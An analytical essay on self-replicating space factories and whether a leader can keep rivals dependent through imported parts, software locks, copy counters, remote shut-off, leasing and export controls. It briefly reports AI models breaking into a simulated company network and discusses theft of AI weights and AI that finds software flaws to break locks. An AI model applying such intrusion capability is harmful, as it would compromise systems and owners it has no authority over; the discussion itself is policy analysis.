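AI can also break into computers without human help. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, though nobody was defending it and a setup error had given the models extra access. Kokotajlo expects the side with the better AI to be very hard to hack. That may be true of a leader's main data centre, but is less likely to be true of every supplier, launch company and factory that exchanges files with it.

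The leader's exposure to distillation also depends on how widely it has to deploy its AI. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the public access to their models, which is how distillers reach them. A space industry that sold only metal or electricity would not have to give outsiders access to its AI, so a follower would have nothing to distil.

The leader's AI would still have to run the factories. On the Moon, computers on Earth could do much of this work despite the short signal delay, and the weights could stay in a few guarded buildings. Among the asteroids, where signals take many minutes, each site would probably need its own copy. The number of copies would then double each time the industry did. After ten doublings from a single site there would be 1,024 copies, and if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of losing at least one would be about 64%. The leader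 could reduce the damage from a theft by giving each site a smaller model trained only for its own work, so that a model stolen from a smelter could run a smelter well but couldn't design a factory.

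## Can a maker keep the machines it releases dependent on it?

Someone who stole a lunar smelter and the AI that ran it would still need the parts that nobody on the Moon could make. If only the leader could supply those parts, it could limit the growth of any factory that a rival had captured or a customer had bought. How much control this gives the leader depends mainly on who else can make the parts, and how soon.

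### A printer that prints half of itself

RepRap is a desktop 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer and colleagues at the University of Bath designed to print parts for more printers. It melts plastic and deposits it in thin layers. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) describes how the first version printed a set of its own parts. People assembled these into a working copy, which then printed one of its own parts.

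The first machine made 48% of the copy's parts, not counting fasteners. Sells thought a revised design could reach 67%, and new print heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic could raise the share to 94%. The remaining 6% would be motors, cables, the heating element and some of the electronics. The RepRap project's website puts the share at 70%. Its developers have printed circuits experimentally, but not chips.

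A plastic bracket and a microcontroller each count as one part in these percentages, which makes the printer look closer to independence than it is. RepRap also cannot print its threaded rods, bearings, toothed belts or motor control boards, as the space engineer Alex Ellery notes in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020).

The RepRap printer spread even though it could not make all of its own parts. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. The team had decided early on that any part the printer could not make had to be cheap and sold worldwide, and it rejected printing methods that needed a laser partly because lasers were expensive. It also gave the design away. Jones and colleagues argued that a machine would spread more slowly if people had to pay to copy it.

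RepRap depends heavily on parts it cannot make, but its designers have no control over who builds one, because anybody can buy parts such as motors. A maker gains control from a part the machine cannot make only if buyers cannot get it elsewhere.

### What lunar designs leave to Earth

The lunar designs rely on outside supply for much the same parts as RepRap. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) concludes that a probe could in theory copy all of its own systems, but proposes bringing circuitry, power cables and the motors' electrical parts from Earth. Making them on site would require far more mining and much more complex factories.

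Metzger and colleagues would import electronics at first for the same reason. The machinery that makes chips is heavy, and copying it would take up much of the industry's output. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of their first 7.7-tonne set of lunar equipment. Before the lunar industry can make its own chips, it has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment and then dust-free laboratories. The first chip-printing machines would run on chips from Earth and would make cruder ones.

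Some imports only improve performance. Shubov would bring turbines for power stations from Earth, at 4 to 5 kilograms per kilowatt. A Stirling engine is much easier to make but weighs 18 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt. A colony that lost its supply of turbines could still generate power, but its new engines would weigh several times as much for the same output.

Other gaps may be harder to fill than the percentages suggest. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that the missing 4–10% consists of the items that are hardest to make, including semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. Wire insulation is also a problem, because nearly all of it on Earth is plastic made from oil or gas. Glass and ceramics can insulate wire, but they are brittle and difficult to apply to fine wire. Marinko, who worked in industrial process engineering, knew of no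 study that had followed even one metal from raw rock to finished machine parts without supplies from Earth.

### Designing the imports away

Ellery, of Carleton University, has spent about a decade trying to avoid this dependence by using simpler parts. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), his general rule is to choose the lowest technology that will do the job, so that local materials can supply as much of it as possible. For insulation he proposes silicone plastics and porcelain, which was used to insulate wiring in old houses. Porcelain would work for power lines but would not help much inside a motor.

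Motors matter most to Ellery because nearly every machine that moves needs them. His group printed motor cores from plastic filled with iron particles. Coils of copper-filled plastic carried small currents but melted at the currents a motor needs, so the group etched coils from copper foil. These worked in a flat motor, but in 2020 the group was still struggling to wind the same foil into a small conventional motor. Ellery (2022) reported in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* that the group had demonstrated printed motors but had not yet printed any active computing devices.

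He would replace chips with vacuum tubes, the glass valves used in early radios and computers, which need only a few materials such as tungsten, nickel and glass. But tubes are bulky, and Ellery and Eiben point out in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that even a modest control chip has about 2,200 logic gates, each of which needs at least one tube. They propose printing small analogue neural networks, circuits that each do one fixed job, instead of general-purpose computers. The group has built one with two artificial neurons that steers a small robot around obstacles.

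A refinery needs a far more capable controller than that, and nobody has shown that tubes could run one. But if Ellery succeeded, anyone with a captured factory could use his designs too. The resulting machine would probably be slower and heavier than the leader's, but the leader could not stop it by withholding chips.

### How imports limit growth

Let v be the share of each new machine's mass that must come from outside. An industry that adds M tonnes of machinery in a year then has to import v × M tonnes of parts. If it starts at 1,000 tonnes and doubles every year, its imports are

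imports in year n = v × 1,000 × 2^(n − 1) tonnes

| Year | Machinery added (tonnes) | Imports at v = 4% | Imports at v = 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 4 |
| 6 | 32,000 | 1,280 | 128 |
| 11 | 1,024,000 | about 41,000 | about 4,100 |

Each kilogram delivered to the Moon requires four kilograms in low Earth orbit, so the parts for the eleventh year would require launching about 164,000 tonnes into that orbit. Cutting v to a tenth of its value would be a great engineering achievement but would delay the problem by only a little over three years, because imports grow tenfold in that time.

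Now suppose the supplier will not or cannot deliver more than S tonnes a year. The industry can then add at most S/v tonnes of machinery a year, so its growth changes from exponential to linear once it reaches that limit. If v is 4% and S is 1,000 tonnes, the limit is 25,000 tonnes a year. The industry reaches it in its sixth year, and at the end of the eleventh it has about 182,000 tonnes of machinery instead of 2 million.

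A leader could hold a customer back this way only if it did not face the same cap itself. If both bought their chips from the same company on Earth, both would slow down, and the chip company would have more power than either. But a leader that made its own chips on the Moon could keep doubling. If the two started at the same size, the leader would be 11 times larger after 11 years, and the gap would keep widening.

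Wear lowers the limit further. If imported parts last ten years on average, the industry must replace about a tenth of them every year. At 250,000 tonnes of machinery, the replacements use up the whole 1,000 tonnes and growth stops. If the supplier cuts off all deliveries, the industry shrinks by about a tenth a year and loses half its capacity in six or seven years. A leader that doubled every year would grow about 100-fold in that time.

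### Withholding parts, keys and salt

Engineers would remove the dependence in most lunar designs if they could. A maker could also create dependence on purpose, and it could withhold several things besides parts.

| What the maker withholds | Effect of a cut-off | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts, such as chips | No new machines once stocks run out, and old ones gradually fail | Stockpiles, other suppliers, parts from broken machines |
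| Consumables, such as lubricants | Work stops when stocks run out | Stockpiles, recycling, substitutes |
| Software keys | Machines can stop the same day | Breaking the lock |
| Calibration | Machines slowly lose accuracy | The owner's own measuring instruments |

Software keys act fastest and weigh nothing, but one successful break may unlock every machine of the same type. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. According to CNN, some of it turned up in Chechnya, where the thieves could not start it because somebody had locked it remotely. They were reportedly looking for a way around the lock, and could still sell the machines for parts.

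Deere also used software to control repairs, and some faults required a tool that only its dealers had. American farmers who did not want to wait for a dealer had been buying pirated copies of Deere's software for years, some from Ukraine. Deere's software locks stopped thieves for a while, but owners with time, money and a strong reason to break them got past them. A follower with a captured factory would have all three, and perhaps also AI that is good at finding software flaws.

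A maker could also keep its customers dependent on it for calibration. Small errors in a replicator's machine tools can add up over the generations, so the owner needs a reliable standard to correct them against. The maker could keep the best measuring instruments at home and check its customers' machines every year. A customer could still make a few generations of copies without this service, but might not notice the errors until the parts no longer fitted.

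Ellery and Eiben designed a lunar replicator to depend on outside supplies for another reason, to stop it from multiplying out of control. It would need ordinary salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without salt it could not make silicone plastics, transparent glass or one kind of magnet for its motors, or renew the molten bath from which it extracts metal. A second safeguard, on the Moon, would control the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from meteorite deposits. Cutting off that supply would stop production of tool steel and vacuum-tube cathodes.

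Ellery and Eiben admit that central depots would become bottlenecks as the number of machines grew, and that the salt switch would not work on Mars. Cutting off the salt would also prevent new factories much sooner than it stopped existing ones, because the factories recycle their salt.

A need for salt from Earth might restrain a runaway machine, but it would do little to restrain a rival, who could buy salt and launch it. A follower with no rocket could try to extract chlorine on the Moon. Ordinary lunar soil contains only a few tens of parts per million of chlorine, so each kilogram would require tens of tonnes of soil. However, a factory that recycled its chlorine carefully might not need much.

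Ellery also considered a counter that lets each machine make only a fixed number of copies. He took the idea from telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time most human cells divide, until the cells stop dividing after about 50 rounds. Cancer cells escape this limit by rebuilding the caps, and Ellery concluded that counters in machines could fail in a similar way. An owner who wanted more copies could also reset the counter.

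### Seeds that farmers have to buy again

Hybrid maize is probably the most successful product that can reproduce but still brings its buyers back every year. A seed company inbreeds two lines of maize for several generations, which makes both weak, and then crosses them. The resulting hybrid is much more vigorous than either parent. If a farmer replants the hybrid's grain, the genes mix again and about half of the extra vigour disappears:

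yield of saved seed ≈ hybrid yield − ½ × (hybrid yield − average yield of the parent lines)

For example, if the parents yielded 2 tonnes a hectare and the hybrid 8, seed saved from the hybrid would yield about 5. Plants grown from saved seed also vary in height and ripen at different times, which makes them harder to harvest.

Farmers accepted this because hybrids were profitable. The economist Zvi Griliches found that Iowa farmers took only about four years in the 1930s to go from planting hybrids on 10% of their maize land to 90%. They could have returned to their old varieties at any time. The companies kept their customers by selling better seed, and did not need to stop farmers from saving seed.

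The company has to protect the parent lines, since anyone who has both can make the hybrid. This is difficult because a bag of hybrid seed often contains a few seeds of the mother line, produced by accidental self-pollination. Competitors learned to plant a bag and look for the small, weak plants that grow from them. In 1994 an American appeals court upheld an award of about $46.7 million to the seed company Pioneer against a rival that had bred lines from Pioneer's material. In 2016 a court sentenced Mo Hailong, who worked for a Chinese seed company, to three years in prison for his part in a scheme to steal parent seed, some of it from fields in Iowa.

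A replicator maker could copy this arrangement by selling factories that build slightly worse factories and keeping the machines that build the best ones. But the worse factories would still reproduce. If their number doubled every 18 months instead of every 12, a follower might accept the slower growth, as a farmer might replant hybrid seed if the company refused to sell any more.

Sterile seed would prevent farmers from replanting part of their harvest. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land received a patent on a way to make plants whose seeds would not grow. The plants carry a gene for a toxin that kills the embryo late in its development, but a piece of DNA blocks the gene. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in an antibiotic, which triggers an enzyme that cuts out that DNA. The farmer's crop grows normally but produces dead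 seeds.

No company has ever sold crops engineered to produce sterile seed. Critics named the technology "Terminator" and feared it would harm poor farmers who rely on saved seed. Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in 1999 not to commercialise it, and in 2000 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention recommended against field trials. The public objected to sterile seed but had long accepted hybrids, although both lead farmers to buy new seed each year. One difference is that hybrids gave farmers a higher yield in return, while sterility gave them almost nothing. The buyers of a seed factory would be governments and large companies, which would probably check for any feature that kept them dependent before they signed.

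### How long dependence lasts

Before the revolution of 1979, the United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran, and afterwards it cut off the spare parts. Iran stripped some aircraft to repair others, smuggled parts in and learned to make many of its own. The United States shredded most of its own retired F-14s to keep their parts from reaching Iran. Some of the Iranian aircraft were still flying more than 40 years after the revolution, but Iran never built a new one.

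A replicator's owner would probably have a similar experience, because upkeep takes far fewer parts than growth. With v at 4% and parts that last ten years, the industry of 1,000 tonnes could double twice on a stockpile of 120 tonnes. If the owner gave up on growth, the same stockpile would keep the original 1,000 tonnes running for 30 years. A maker that cuts off supply can therefore keep a rival small but would struggle to shut it down.

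Withholding a part also gives the rival a strong reason to make it. In early 1942 Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. American factories made about 8,000 tonnes of synthetic rubber in 1941 and more than 700,000 in 1944. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) calculates that output grew 4.65-fold a year, the fastest of the wartime cases it compares. The United States had large chemical and oil companies, and chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, so this is close to the best case for a follower.

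Advanced chips have taken longer. In September 2020 American rules cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made its best phone chips. Huawei had stockpiled chips, but its phone business still shrank drastically. Almost three years later it released a phone with an advanced chip that SMIC had made in China using foreign machines. China still had no commercial EUV machine of its own in late 2026, eight years after the United States began pressing the Dutch to withhold theirs.

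Denain and Rivière also concluded that if robot production grew quickly, the first components to run out would be precision reducers. These gearboxes turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The typical humanoid robot in their calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so even if humanoid makers bought them all, each type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. This is the S/v limit again, with parts per robot in place of a share of mass. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so they are still far below the limit.

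The limit will probably not last long. Reducers require accuracy of a few micrometres and can be made without clean rooms, whereas chips require accuracy of nanometres. Chinese firms are already undercutting the established Japanese makers. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think that a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. More dexterous hands could make the limit last longer, since they could triple the number of reducers in each robot. A maker that relied on reducers to control its customers might have several years before they found another supplier, or more than a decade if it relied on the most advanced chips.

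Space industry may not need the most advanced chips, however. Metzger and colleagues expected crude chips, which many companies can make, to be good enough for lunar machines. If the leader designed its factories around special chips that nobody else sold, a follower's engineers could redesign the control boards around ordinary ones. That would take time, and they would have to rewrite much of the software and accept some loss of performance.

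A maker that wants to keep its customers dependent therefore has good reason not to cut them off. While the parts are cheap and arrive on time, developing replacements is expensive and brings little immediate benefit, which is why most RepRap owners buy motors instead of trying to print them. Once a supplier has cut off one customer, the others have reason to stockpile parts and look for substitutes.

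## Would a leader sell seed factories, and with what safeguards?

A maker can control customers through spare parts only if it sells them factories. A company or country that had spent fifteen years and many billions on a seed factory might prefer to keep every copy and sell only metal, fuel or electricity. Whether it also sold factories would depend on what it would lose by selling them and what it still needed from others.

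### The arithmetic of a sale

Suppose a leader has 1,024 factories after ten doublings and sells some of them. If everybody's factories then double at the same rate, the ratio of the leader's factories to the buyers' does not change after the sale. The last column gives the head start that would produce the same ratio if the doubling time D is one year.

| Factories sold | Factories kept | Leader's size relative to all buyers together | Equivalent head start |
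|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 10 years |
| 10 | 1,014 | 101 | 6.7 years |
| 100 | 924 | 9.2 | 3.2 years |
| 512 | 512 | 1 | none |

Selling factories barely slows the leader, which can replace one in about 12 hours and 100 in about 54 days. The lasting disadvantage is that the buyers can now grow too. If 100 buyers take one factory each, the leader still has 924 times as many factories as each of them, so it has little to fear unless they act together.

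How much of its advantage the leader gives up by selling also depends on how soon the buyer could have managed alone. A rival two years from running its own seed factory would have faced a leader 4,096 times its size, and selling it a factory today cuts that advantage by a factor of four. For a country ten years away, the factor is about 1,000. By this measure, the leader gives up least by selling to its closest competitor, but that is probably the customer its government would most want to refuse.

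Every buyer can also become a seller. A year after the first sale, the customer has a second factory, which it can sell cheaply because it has no development costs to recover. The leader would therefore have to earn most of its money from the first few sales and find some way to stop customers from reselling.

### Why a leader might sell anyway

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country with a lead in AI would find it hard not to sell, because AI labour is worth most when combined with manual workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are abroad. If the United States led, its AI systems might show workers in Germany how to build robots with the machines their factories already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany.

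Competition between sellers would add to the pressure. A single American AI company could charge German firms monopoly prices, but several would undercut one another until the German firms kept most of the gains. The American government could ban such deals, giving up income now for a larger share of the world economy later, but it might lose the customers to Chinese companies anyway. Davidson wonders whether American companies could instead tell their AIs not to help foreign firms copy the technology.

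His argument fits factories on Earth better than factories on the Moon, because the Moon has no workforce like Germany's to hire. A leader whose lunar industry could make everything it needed would have little reason to trade. Until then, the leader would need chips, launches and precision parts, and its suppliers could ask for a seed factory as part of the price.

Davidson made a similar point about ASML in an online exchange with Kokotajlo. If the leading AI company offered ASML poor terms, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it or outbidding it for its own suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep their most valuable knowledge on offline computers and in people's heads. He also thought that starting again with ASML's suppliers would delay the leader by many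 months.

Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best technology, sell its second best, and spend the income on materials and labour for its own robot economy. He assumed that nobody else had comparable AI, so the second best would still be better than anything else on the market. Once the robot economy had outgrown the rest of the world, the leader would no longer need the money.

A leader could sell its second-best seed factories and keep the best for itself, much as seed companies sell hybrid maize and keep the parent lines. If it sold one factory that doubled every 18 months and kept 1,023 that doubled every 12, after ten years it would be about 10,300 times larger than its customer, compared with 1,023 times if both doubled at the same rate. This works only while there is one seller, because a second company with a good seed factory could win the customer by offering its best model.

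### Hoarding against trading

Kokotajlo had defended a stronger position in 2019, in the post that compared leaks with the speed of research. He thought a leading AI project could keep its discoveries secret for years and rely on its backers' money, as DeepMind did while losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

Christiano replied in the comments with a version of his objection to Bostrom. Companies use the income from their inventions to finance new ones, so a project that refused to sell would soon have fewer inventions than its ordinary competitors. Wei Dai, another commenter, added that if AI research were driving such fast growth, it would probably absorb at least a tenth of all economic output, and not even Google could spend that much without earning something back. Kokotajlo accepted much of this, agreeing that in a fast-growing economy the investors who could afford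 the project one year would be poor compared with those of the next. He still thought a government could keep its technology to itself, because it could tax the whole growing economy to pay for the project.

Wei Dai also suggested the compromise of selling the service while keeping the technology. Google earns money from its search engine without showing anyone its algorithms. A leader that sold only metal or power would do the same.

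Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had mistaken a lead in secret ideas for a lead in time. Suppose a leader knows 30 things its rivals don't, and the rivals learn ten a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If AI makes everyone ten times faster, the same 30 secrets put it less than four months ahead. A leader that keeps its discoveries secret can keep its lead in time only if it makes a large share of the world's discoveries itself. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the important research might be enough.

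Factories keep their value even when ideas leak. If a leader has 1,024 factories to a rival's one and both grow at the same rate, that ratio stays the same however fast the leader's ideas leak. The leader could therefore be fairly relaxed about selling ideas to a rival that already had a seed, unless those ideas helped the rival's factories double faster.

### Sealed factories and approved products

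The most detailed plans for distributing replicators safely come from molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build products atom by atom. Its supporters worried that tiny machines might copy themselves out of control. Nobody has built their replicators either, but most of the controls they proposed could apply to a lunar factory.

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, imagined a sealed factory the size of a microwave oven that would make only approved products, which could include another factory with the same restrictions. The simplest version holds a fixed set of designs, with no way to add more. A more flexible version needs permission from a central computer before each job and checks that every design has a valid cryptographic signature. It reports any tampering as it happens, so that the police can arrest the owner, and permanently disables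 itself if it loses its connection.

Phoenix and Treder recognised the main danger, that one person who got past the controls could build an unrestricted factory and hand out copies. They still thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", which seems optimistic after farmers used pirated software to get past John Deere's. The police also couldn't arrest a government for opening its factory on the Moon. Phoenix and Treder warned too that very strict limits would encourage black markets and independent development, which would be far easier once everyone knew the technology worked.

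A list of approved products would be harder to write for a lunar factory than for a nanofactory. A nanofactory needs special machinery for placing atoms, which ordinary products don't contain. Phoenix and Treder could therefore let customers design almost anything out of ready-made blocks of a billion atoms each. But a lunar factory consists of excavators, furnaces, motors and robots, which are also what a customer would want it to make. The customer could assemble these into a second factory if the list allowed them, but would have little reason to buy the first one if it didn't.

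Chris Phoenix and the engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2004 that factories could multiply quickly and still be safe, since they would not need to move about or live off natural resources. A seed factory does have to live off natural resources, because its purpose is to grow from the local soil.

### Instructions from outside

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed leaving the instructions out of the factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes this "broadcast architecture" in detail. A central computer sends orders to many simple constructors, much as a cell's nucleus sends out copies of its genetic instructions for up to ten million ribosomes to follow in making proteins. The constructors can be small because they store no plans, the operator can switch them to a new product immediately, and none can work without the computer's orders. The 1980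 NASA team had also considered running its lunar factory from Earth.

A customer could defeat this arrangement by recording the instructions. Encryption protects a signal on its way to the factory, but the factory must turn it into motor movements, which the customer can record with a sensor on each motor. Once the factory had copied itself, the customer would have a recording of how to build one. The recording would show how the central computer handled the faults that occurred during that copying but not how it would have handled others, so the first attempts to replay it would probably fail. A leader could make recordings even less useful by having its AI steer every step from live camera images.

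### Limits on copies and remote shut-off

Merkle and Freitas also helped to write the Foresight Guidelines, safety rules that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, drew up in 1999–2000. By their account, the guidelines would let anyone buy end products unless the products threatened global security, but restrict manufacturing capability to responsible organisations. Replicators should keep a record of their copying, stop working on a set date, and depend on a broadcast or on artificial vitamin parts. Their makers should encrypt the blueprint so that a single copying error turns it into nonsense.

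A copy counter like the one Ellery considered must also limit the copies that each copy makes. If a licence allows each factory three copies, and each copy has the same allowance, the total is unlimited. If the allowance instead falls by one each time the factories double, one factory with an allowance of five becomes 32 factories and copying stops. But the customer can then practise tampering on 32 counters, and resetting just one would let copying resume.

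A remote switch would let the leader stop a customer's factories at any time, as long as the signal got through. If the factories stop whenever they lose contact, a broken antenna could shut down an industry and let the metal solidify in its furnaces. If they can run for a month without contact, a customer can cut the antenna and use that month to try to disable the switch. The switch also endangers honest customers, because anyone who stole the key could stop all their factories at once.

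Buyers might refuse a machine if they merely suspected it had such a switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches.

### Leasing and inspection

A leader could lease its factories and keep legal ownership of every copy. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question about seeds in 2013. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, had planted soybeans descended from Monsanto's patented variety for eight seasons without paying for a licence. The court ruled unanimously that buying patented seeds did not give him the right to grow more, and he had to pay about $84,000. It limited the ruling to his case and did not decide the question for other self-replicating products. A leader could sue a company on similar grounds, but could hardly collect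 from a government that refused to pay.

Rent in factories would protect the leader better than rent in money. Suppose a customer starts with one factory, doubles its stock every year and hands over a quarter of the new ones. It then grows 1.75-fold a year and has about 269 factories after ten years instead of 1,024. A leader that kept 1,023 factories and doubled them every year would be about 3,900 times larger by then, even without counting the rent. But each year the customer would have more to gain by defaulting, and would be better able to defend itself if it did.

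Inspectors could check that customers were keeping to the agreement. The Moon would make this easier, because a factory that draws 1.7 megawatts needs thousands of square metres of solar panels and gives off a lot of heat. A satellite already in lunar orbit can photograph objects as small as the abandoned bases of the Apollo landers, which are a few metres across. A customer could put a workshop underground, but its power supply would be harder to hide.

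The frequency of inspections matters because the number of factories can double between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, about enough for one bomb, within a month, because a country might turn it into a weapon in roughly that time. Inspectors who visited once a year could arrive after a customer had doubled a hidden stock of factories and moved it elsewhere.

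### What nuclear exporters sold

Governments have sold dangerous industrial technology under safeguards since the 1950s. Civil nuclear exporters usually sell reactors and fuel but try not to sell plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, because those plants can produce material for bombs. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to do without both kinds of plant and bought four reactors from South Korea.

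Early sales had weaker conditions. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s on a promise of peaceful use, without inspections. India made plutonium in it and used the plutonium in a 1974 nuclear explosion that it called peaceful. The following year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. It won the order partly because it included this technology, which the United States had refused to do. Davidson describes this sort of competition. Supplier countries responded to the Indian test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed common conditions so that customers could not simply go to the least careful seller.

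Inspections and fuel supply have both failed at times. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly to check declared material. The IAEA then obtained wider powers, but only in countries that accept them. In 2005, Russia agreed to supply the fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and take it back after use, so Iran had no need to make fuel for that reactor, but it continued to build its own enrichment plant.

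Iran had got its first centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from A. Q. Khan's network. Khan had worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took its designs home to Pakistan. Urenco had sold nothing to Iran, North Korea or Libya, but from about 1987 Khan's network sold them centrifuge technology, using workshops and trading companies in several countries. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya, and the network collapsed within months.

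A nuclear reactor can't build another reactor, and Khan's network had to make and ship the thousands of centrifuges its customers needed. Those shipments helped intelligence agencies find the network. Someone reselling seed factories would have to deliver only one, which could then build more. Selling a seed factory is like selling both an enrichment plant and the workshop that makes its centrifuges, the kind of sale nuclear exporters now try hardest to avoid.

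### How American chip controls have worked

Advanced AI chips are a closer match in one respect, because private companies make them and badly want to sell them. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

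The government then struggled to decide who should receive the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that officials cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, although it had empty offices and ties to a blacklisted firm. Officials could make the same mistake about the buyer of a seed factory, and a single sale could be enough to let that buyer build more factories.

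China also limited the sales. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached the country (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August China let the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s but required them to keep most of their allowance abroad (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chinese chipmakers were taking over the home market. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter, but by 18 November it had stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). Fear of dependence might likewise lead a country to turn down a seed factory, especially if it was close to building its own.

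Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a US rule to close this route, and the rule took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is the equivalent of about 760 H200s, and operators can't avoid it by dividing the chips among linked sites. The rule also covers chips whose owners change their use after export. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American companies there.

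Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. A leader that leased out factories could impose new conditions in the same way, but only while it could still switch the factories off or take them back.

The United States still had no general system for checking where its chips were. The proposed Chip Security Act would require one, based on inspections, declarations by companies or signals from the chips. The industry's trade association called the idea "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November Congress was considering adding the act to the annual defence bill.

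Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which would let a smuggler move the chips before the inspectors arrived. The bill also gives officials up to a year to introduce the requirement. If a customer's hidden factories doubled every year, there would be twice as many after a year's delay.

A leader would have to settle on its safeguards before delivering the first seed factory, because a customer with a working factory and its own supply of vitamin parts would not need a second delivery. A government that regrets selling chips, by contrast, can stop selling them. The customer keeps the chips it has, but those chips become outdated, wear out and can't make more chips.

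## Could a later generation that doubles faster overtake the first?

A follower that copied the leader's factory perfectly would stay behind by the same ratio for as long as both kept growing. To overtake the leader, it would need a factory that doubles faster. Followers have overtaken industrial leaders this way before.

### When the two would meet

Suppose that the leader starts with one seed that doubles every D1 years. The follower starts L years later with a seed of the same size, and its machines double every D2 years, where D2 is shorter than D1. At time t the leader's industry is 2^(t/D1) times the size of a seed, and the follower's is 2^((t − L)/D2) times. They are equal when the exponents are equal:

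t/D1 = (t − L)/D2

Solving for t gives the time at which they meet:

t = L × D1/(D1 − D2)

By then the leader has doubled t/D1 = L/(D1 − D2) times. The table shows two cases in which the leader has a four-year start and doubles every 12 months.

| Year | Leader | Follower, D2 = 6 months | Follower, D2 = 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 6 |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 256 |
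| 16 | 65,536 | about 17 million | 65,536 |

The follower starts four doublings behind. If its machines double every six months and the leader's double every year, it gains one doubling a year and catches up in year 8. If its machines double every nine months, it gains a third of a doubling a year and catches up in year 16. If they double every 11 months, it catches up in year 48.

A rich follower could catch up sooner by starting with more seeds. Four seeds instead of one would put it two doublings closer to the leader, so it would draw level in year 6 in the first case and year 10 in the second.

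### The leader's reply

The formula applies only while the leader keeps building its old machines. If, in the six-month case, the leader switches to the new generation one year after the follower starts, it will have 32 units to the follower's 4. Both then double every six months, so the ratio stays at 8 to 1. Each further year of delay would halve the ratio, until the two were level four years after the follower started. If the new machines doubled every nine months instead, each halving would take three years.

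To switch, the leader has to copy the follower's design or develop its own. Suppose the follower spent five years developing its new generation and the leader needed 70% as long to copy it, as Mansfield's imitators did. The copy would take three and a half years. If the leader started only when the follower's seed landed, it would be about 1.4 times larger than the follower when it finished. But it would probably hear of the follower's plans much sooner. If it heard 18 months into the follower's five years, the slow end of Mansfield's range, and started at once, it would have the new machines ready when the seed landed and would stay 16 times larger.

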